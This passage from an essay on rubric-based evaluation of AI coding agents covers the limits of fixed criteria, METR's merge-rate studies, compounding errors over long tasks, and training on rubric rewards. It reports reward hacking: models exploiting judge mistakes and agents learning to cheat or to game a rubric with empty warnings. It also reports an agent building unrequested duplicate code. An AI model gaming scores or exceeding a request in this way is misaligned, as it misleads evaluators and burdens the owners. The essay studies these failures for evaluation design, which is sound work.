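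- Merging questions raised their average relevance, because a merged question touches more of the task. Anyone who picks rubrics by average relevance will therefore tend to get bundled questions.
- Moving weight from essential questions to minor ones affected only one of the 17 measurements, the only one that uses the weights.
- Rigid questions were harder to detect in the command-line rubrics. The rating for how essential the questions were fell by 0.42, compared with 0.87 in the office rubrics.

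The last result is discouraging for coding rubrics, since over-specification is one of their most common faults. The experiment planted only one type of fault at a time, while real rubrics tend to have several milder ones. It didn't cover gates or penalties, or test whether repairing a fault makes the scores more accurate.

Missing questions have to be found another way, because there is no text to inspect. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires at least one question for every explicit requirement in the request. It also requires each rubric to give clearly different scores to an expert's work and to a deliberately degraded version. An evaluator could run this second check on the token task by putting the old column back into a correct migration and scoring both versions. If the score doesn't fall, either the rubric doesn't cover the column's removal or the judge overlooked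 that the column was back.

Planted faults can test human reviewers too. If an engineer reviews the token rubric and doesn't object to a planted question about a `token_hash` column, they have probably missed real faults of that kind.

### The checks in order

For a rubric like this one, it makes sense to start with the checks that need no graded attempts:

1. Ask a second engineer to list the requirements without seeing the rubric, and compare the two lists.
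2. Go through the questions and weights with the nine failure types in hand.
3. Grade two correct solutions with different designs and explain every lost point.
4. Damage a correct solution in one place at a time and confirm that the right question fails.
5. Grade the same attempts again, together with near-identical copies, and look at the largest differences.
6. Write a second rubric from scratch and see whether it ranks the attempts in the same order.
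7. Compare the scores with trusted tests or engineers' rankings, separately for the strongest agent, and read the attempts on which they disagree most.

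## What a fixed rubric leaves out

A rubric can pass all seven checks and still give full marks to work that a careful engineer would reject. Suppose a new attempt at the token task, E, satisfies all ten questions and scores 18/18 = 1.00. To save database queries, its agent made the service remember each successful login for a day. If a customer cancels a stolen token, the thief can therefore keep using it until the next day. To answer Q6, whether authentication works, a judge would probably test a made-up token, not one that was recently cancelled.

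An engineer who reads the whole patch could object to this, because nothing confines the engineer to ten questions.

### Faults that nobody listed

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any fixed list of criteria will miss important features of some of the work it is used to grade. He studies how university teachers grade essays, designs and other open-ended work. He once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, and the collection was still incomplete, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. A rubric is therefore a sample of the possible criteria, however carefully the teacher chooses it.

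Gerek and colleagues also treat a rubric as a sample. Omissions that help one agent and hurt another can partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but not in a single attempt. This matters to the owners of the web service because they have only one migration to deploy.

Sadler also objects to adding up separate judgements, because two features together can matter more or less than they do apart. Attempt B loses 2 points for deleting the old column too early and 1 point for not warning the owners that the deletion is irreversible. With both faults, the owners cause an outage and only then discover that they can't undo the deletion, but the weighted average still subtracts 3 points. An evaluator could add a question for this pair, but nobody will write one for each of the 45 pairs that ten questions form.

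Sadler proposes a strict two-part test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The evaluator first tries to find or construct outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, then poor work that is strong on all of them. The list is sufficient only if the evaluator can produce neither. Attempt E shows that the token rubric fails the second part.

He exempts one kind of work, which he says is more common in technological fields. If the task is to devise a method for solving a class of problems, a teacher may need only three criteria: whether the method works, how efficient it is, and how well it handles difficult cases. Some programming tasks are like this, but the quality of work on the token task also depends on what the agent tells the owners and the state it leaves the code in.

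Sadler's evidence comes mainly from conversations with academics and from earlier research on judgement. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) observed grading more directly by asking twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to refine, check or justify a grade.

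This shows how experienced people grade, but it doesn't show that their grades are right. Sadler himself lists well-known faults of overall judgements. For example, an average essay looks worse after a run of excellent ones, and graders become stricter or more lenient as they tire. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) concludes that university grading is so complex and intuitive that graders will inevitably differ. An overall judgement can catch a problem that nobody listed, but a second grader might not agree that it is a problem.

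### What reviewers find after the tests pass

Two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, show how much a fixed check of code can miss. The first, *Research Update* (August 2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge.

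Four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other code quality problems. One also lacked some core functionality. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original work took.

METR's reviewers answered five yes-or-no questions about each patch and counted it as mergeable only if it had none of the five faults. METR calls this a holistic review, but in this report's terms it is a short rubric made up entirely of gating questions. The study is therefore better evidence for adding a rubric to the tests than for replacing a rubric with an overall judgement. It is also small, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and style.

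The second study came closer to a real overall judgement. METR reported in March 2026 that four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects had reviewed 296 patches by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before.

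The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, and the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate.

Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't take the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to a review.

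Overall judgements can be unreliable. Nearly a third of the human patches that a project had once accepted failed a second review. On average, the maintainers rated the same patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. The conditions were also artificial because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

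Both studies compare people's judgements with tests, and neither measures how often a maintainer would reject a patch that satisfies a good rubric. A rubric should miss less than the tests did, because an evaluator can write questions about documentation, style and conventions in advance, as the maintainers who write FrontierCode's questions do. But like a test result, a rubric score contains no information about properties that nobody included, so someone who isn't limited to the rubric has to look for those.

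### When good parts make a poor whole

Faults can also arise from how the parts of a task affect one another. Suppose an evaluator divides the token task into five stages: finding every use of the tokens, choosing a hash, writing the migration, switching the code over and checking the result. The evaluator tests each stage separately, starting the agent each time from a repository where the earlier stages were done correctly. The agent passes each stage 90% of the time.

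Multiplying the 90% success rates for the five stages gives a predicted success rate of 0.9⁵ = 59% for the whole task. If the agent completes the task only 30% of the time, the stage scores don't capture something that affects whether it succeeds.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose that benchmarks of long tasks should report this gap. They call it the horizon residual and define it as

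Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

where P_expected is the product of the stage rates and P_observed is the success rate on the full task. In the example, Γ = ln(0.59/0.30) = 0.68. A residual of zero means that the stages predict the whole correctly. A negative one means that the agent does better on the full task than predicted, perhaps because it notices and repairs its own mistakes.

If the evaluator can also check each stage during the full runs, the residual can be divided among the stages:

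Γ = Σ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the success rate at stage i from a clean start, and rᵢ is the success rate at that stage in full runs that have passed every earlier stage. If the whole gap in the example came from the final check, the agent's success rate there would have fallen from 90% to 46%. The cause could still lie in an earlier stage. The check might be harder because the agent wrote a confusing migration, or because the transcript had grown so long that the agent lost track of what it had changed.

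Peng, Lyu and colleagues haven't yet calculated a residual for a real benchmark, but they cite results that suggest it could be large. The ChainSWE benchmark gives agents a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each bug from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs the same agents could fix from correct code.

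The size of a residual, and possibly its sign, depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Starting an agent at the third stage also gives it a hint, because the completed work shows what the first two stages required. Peng, Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the division in advance and trusting a conclusion only if other reasonable divisions support it.

Applying the rubric to a complete attempt avoids part of this problem, because the verdicts then include the effects of the agent's earlier work. But a "no" on Q6 doesn't show whether authentication was hard in itself or whether an earlier mistake made it hard. Good scores on separate exercises for each part of a migration would be weak evidence that an agent can carry out a whole migration.

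### Design choices that cause trouble later

Even a complete attempt ends before the consequences of some choices appear. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies these consequences by making agents extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design.

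In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint requires the tool to handle only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass the first checkpoint easily, but then has to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth. An agent that puts each language behind a common interface avoids these rewrites.

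A rubric for the first checkpoint might well give both designs the same score. The evaluator could add a question about support for other languages, but the first specification doesn't require it. If no other languages were ever needed, the common interface would be unnecessary work, and a question requiring it would be over-specified.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 28.1% without the tests carried over from earlier ones. To measure the state of the code, they gave each function a "mass":

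mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where complexity is a standard count of the independent paths through a function. It rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose during 75.5%. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered both figures at the start but didn't slow their growth.

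These results show that code gets messier while pass rates fall, but they don't show that the mess causes the failures, since later checkpoints may be harder. All the models tested are also older than the current leading ones. The method is still useful for grading design because it uses an actual next request instead of a guess about the future.

For the token task, the next request could be to let each customer have two tokens at once, so they can replace an old one without interruption. An attempt that overwrote the single token column with hashes would need another migration, while one that put the hashes in a separate table might need only a few new lines. Both designs are acceptable answers to the original request, so the first rubric shouldn't penalise either, but a second task would show which is easier to extend.

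### Hazards and unneeded work

A rubric can capture some of the judgement people expect from a senior engineer. In one sudo L7 task, the user asks the agent to correct a misspelled variable in Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from text files. The correction takes one line, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads incoming traffic across several servers. The rubric by Heiner and colleagues covers whether the agent notices this risk and tells the user before anyone deploys the change.

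Another task tests restraint. The user of an app for charitable giving asks for a way to split donations between several organisations, which the app can already do. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures, even though it came across the existing code while working. All 267 of its tests and four browser tests passed, but the project now had two implementations of the same feature. The rubric rewards an agent for pointing to the existing feature and asking what else the user needs.

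If every request in a benchmark hid a danger, an agent could do well by raising alarms about everything, and if every request were harmless, it could do well by never questioning anything. Heiner and colleagues include both kinds of request, but they haven't published separate results for each, so it isn't known whether agents that are good at spotting hazards are also more likely to object to harmless requests.

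In both cases the rubric works because its writer knew a fact about the repository that the request left out. The writer of the Terraform rubric knew what deployment would do, and the writer of the donation rubric knew that the feature existed. An engineer without that knowledge would have written a rubric about the spelling of a variable or the quality of a donation form, and Opus's 267 tests would have counted in its favour.

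Restraint is harder to cover than hazards. A hazard is a definite fact, and one question can be enough. But an agent can do unneeded work in countless ways, and an author can't list them all. In the token task it might add a page for managing tokens, a limit on requests per minute or a new logging system. Few of sudo L7's gating questions concern this kind of choice: only 14 of the 374 carry the label for practical judgement, which includes reusing existing features and avoiding complexity. (Others may cover it under a different label, such as questioning the user's assumptions.)

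An evaluator could include a general question about whether the agent built anything the owners didn't need. The judge would then have to decide what the owners need, so the question is a small overall judgement inside the rubric. It is still worth including if the reference answer gives examples of acceptable additions, such as a test for the new login code, and of unacceptable ones. Without such a question, unneeded work can't lower an ordinary weighted average unless it breaks something else.

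### Choosing between two attempts

A rubric's verdicts can be mostly right and still put two attempts in the wrong order. Graded correctly, attempt A scores 15/18 on the token rubric and attempt B scores 14/18. If the judge wrongly fails A on Q4, which has a weight of 2, but gets the other 19 answers right, A drops to 13/18 and ranks below B.

In the study where models matched an engineer on 85% or 86% of single verdicts, Heiner and colleagues also asked the engineer which of two attempts at the same task was better. There were only 15 such pairs, from five tasks. A second engineer agreed with the first on 14 pairs, Gemini 4 Argon on 14, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9.

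Astra's result looks much worse than one would expect from its verdicts, but 15 pairs are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for 9 out of 15 is 32% to 84%, which includes both pure guessing and quite good agreement. The interval for 14 out of 15 is 68% to nearly 100%, so the two overlap. Two equally good raters judging separate sets of 15 pairs would still score at least five pairs apart about 8% of the time. Astra also scored lowest of three models, and the lowest of several results often looks bad by luck alone.

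The study shows that an evaluator should measure a model's ability to judge details separately from its ability to judge whole attempts. It doesn't show that models which judge details well are poor at judging whole attempts. Sadler describes the opposite pattern among teachers, who often agree on an essay's overall grade while disagreeing about the separate criteria. He attributes part of this agreement to the fact that many combinations of marks add up to a middling total.

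An evaluator who wants to rank attempts needs many more pairs, chosen to include close ones. Nearly any judge can tell a working migration from one that locks every customer out, so results on easy pairs are weak evidence of how well a judge handles difficult ones. While developing a task, Heiner and colleagues also check whether grades from its rubric rank attempts as an engineer would. They don't report how often this check fails.

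### Training agents on rubric scores

A rubric's omissions matter more when a developer uses the score to train an agent, because the score then shapes the agent's work as well as measuring it. The agent attempts many tasks, a judge grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Mehta and colleagues used this method to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 writing and planning requests, with the share of criteria that a response satisfied as the reward. They report that on requests held back from training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model from the same family with roughly 60 times as many parameters met 73.9% without this training.

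The model might have learned only what these rubrics reward, so its results on other groups' benchmarks are more informative. It improved from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, which tests following complex instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which uses conversations with several turns. GLM 4.6, a larger model trained with rubric rewards in a simulated company, also improved on outside tests, rising from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, where agents use many software tools.

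The figures for Qwen3-4B come from a single training run, so another run could give a noticeably different gain. None of the training used coding tasks, but the gains on outside benchmarks show that a model can learn something general from rubrics.

They don't show that further training would remain safe. Mehta and colleagues describe how a reward can go wrong. Suppose a user is reading an economics article in Spanish, summarises it fluently, and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and a model trained on it would learn to ignore the context. Errors by the judge are also a risk, because a model in training tends to find and exploit whatever the judge mistakenly rewards.

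There is some evidence of this kind of narrow learning. IFEval, an older benchmark, uses 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as avoiding a certain letter. Mehta and colleagues note that a model can write nonsense and still pass, and they cite research in which models tuned to such instructions didn't generalise to new ones. METR also warns that improving agents against automatic scores may encourage cheating without making them more useful. Mehta and colleagues compared some responses from before and after their own training and found no general decline in quality, but people reading a sample can miss a rare problem.

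With the token rubric, rewarding Q7 might lead an agent to warn the owners that every change is irreversible, which would raise its score but make the warnings useless. The reward also wouldn't discourage E's shortcut of remembering logins for a day, because no question covers it. If the shortcut made the login code easier to get right, training could make it more common.

A developer can check whether an agent is learning the rubric instead of the work by keeping some questions and tasks out of training and having engineers compare attempts from before and after training. The engineers shouldn't know which attempts are newer or how they scored. The agent is probably learning the rubric if its rubric score keeps rising while the engineers' preferences stop changing.

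### Combining a rubric with an overall judgement

Several evaluations already combine an overall judgement with fixed categories or criteria. METR asked its maintainers for a decision on each patch, then for the main reason for any rejection, an estimate of progress from 0 to 100%, and their confidence. The decision was open-ended, but the reasons fell into fixed categories that METR could count. FrontierCode uses hidden tests alongside its rubric, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. There, a maintainer makes the overall judgement in advance by choosing the blockers.

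"Would you merge this?" is more useful as a separate question than as an eleventh item in the token rubric, because a disagreement between its answer and the rubric score often reveals a fault in one of them. Sadler points out that including an overall item of this kind counts the other criteria twice, since the grader has already considered them. It would also mix a stable measure with a less stable one.

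The disagreement is informative only if the two judgements are independent. Sadler cites research in which inexperienced graders first chose a total from their general impression and then distributed the points among the criteria to match it. If the same engineer answers the ten questions and gives the overall verdict, the two will probably agree for the same reason. The engineer should give the verdict before seeing the scores, and another person or a model should answer the questions.

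Teams should use the rubric for questions that need the same standard every time, such as which of two agents is better at these tasks, whether a new version has improved, and which parts of the work it still gets wrong. An engineer should decide whether to deploy a particular attempt, whether an unexpected solution is acceptable, and whether a fault the rubric doesn't cover is serious. When the decision is hard to reverse, a second engineer's review is worthwhile, given how often METR's maintainers rejected work that their own projects had accepted.

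Engineers can't read every attempt, so the evaluator has to choose which ones they read. For a deployment, they should read any attempt that passes the gate and is about to go live. For a benchmark, they can read a random sample of the passing attempts to estimate how often the rubric misses a serious fault. If they read n attempts and find no serious unlisted fault, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after thirty clean attempts it could still be as high as 10%.

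When an engineer and the rubric disagree, the right response depends on the cause. If the engineer accepts an attempt that the rubric fails, the question may be over-specified, the verdict may be wrong, or the engineer may have missed the fault. If the engineer rejects an attempt that the rubric passes and can say why, that reason could become a new question. If the engineer can't give a clear reason, the rejection needs a second opinion before anyone changes the rubric.

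New questions belong in the next version of the rubric, and the judge must then grade all the attempts again. If the evaluator lowered only E's score, they would be holding E to a stricter standard than the other attempts. Here the engineer can say exactly what is wrong, so the next version should ask whether a cancelled token stops working immediately. The owners can send E back without waiting for that version.
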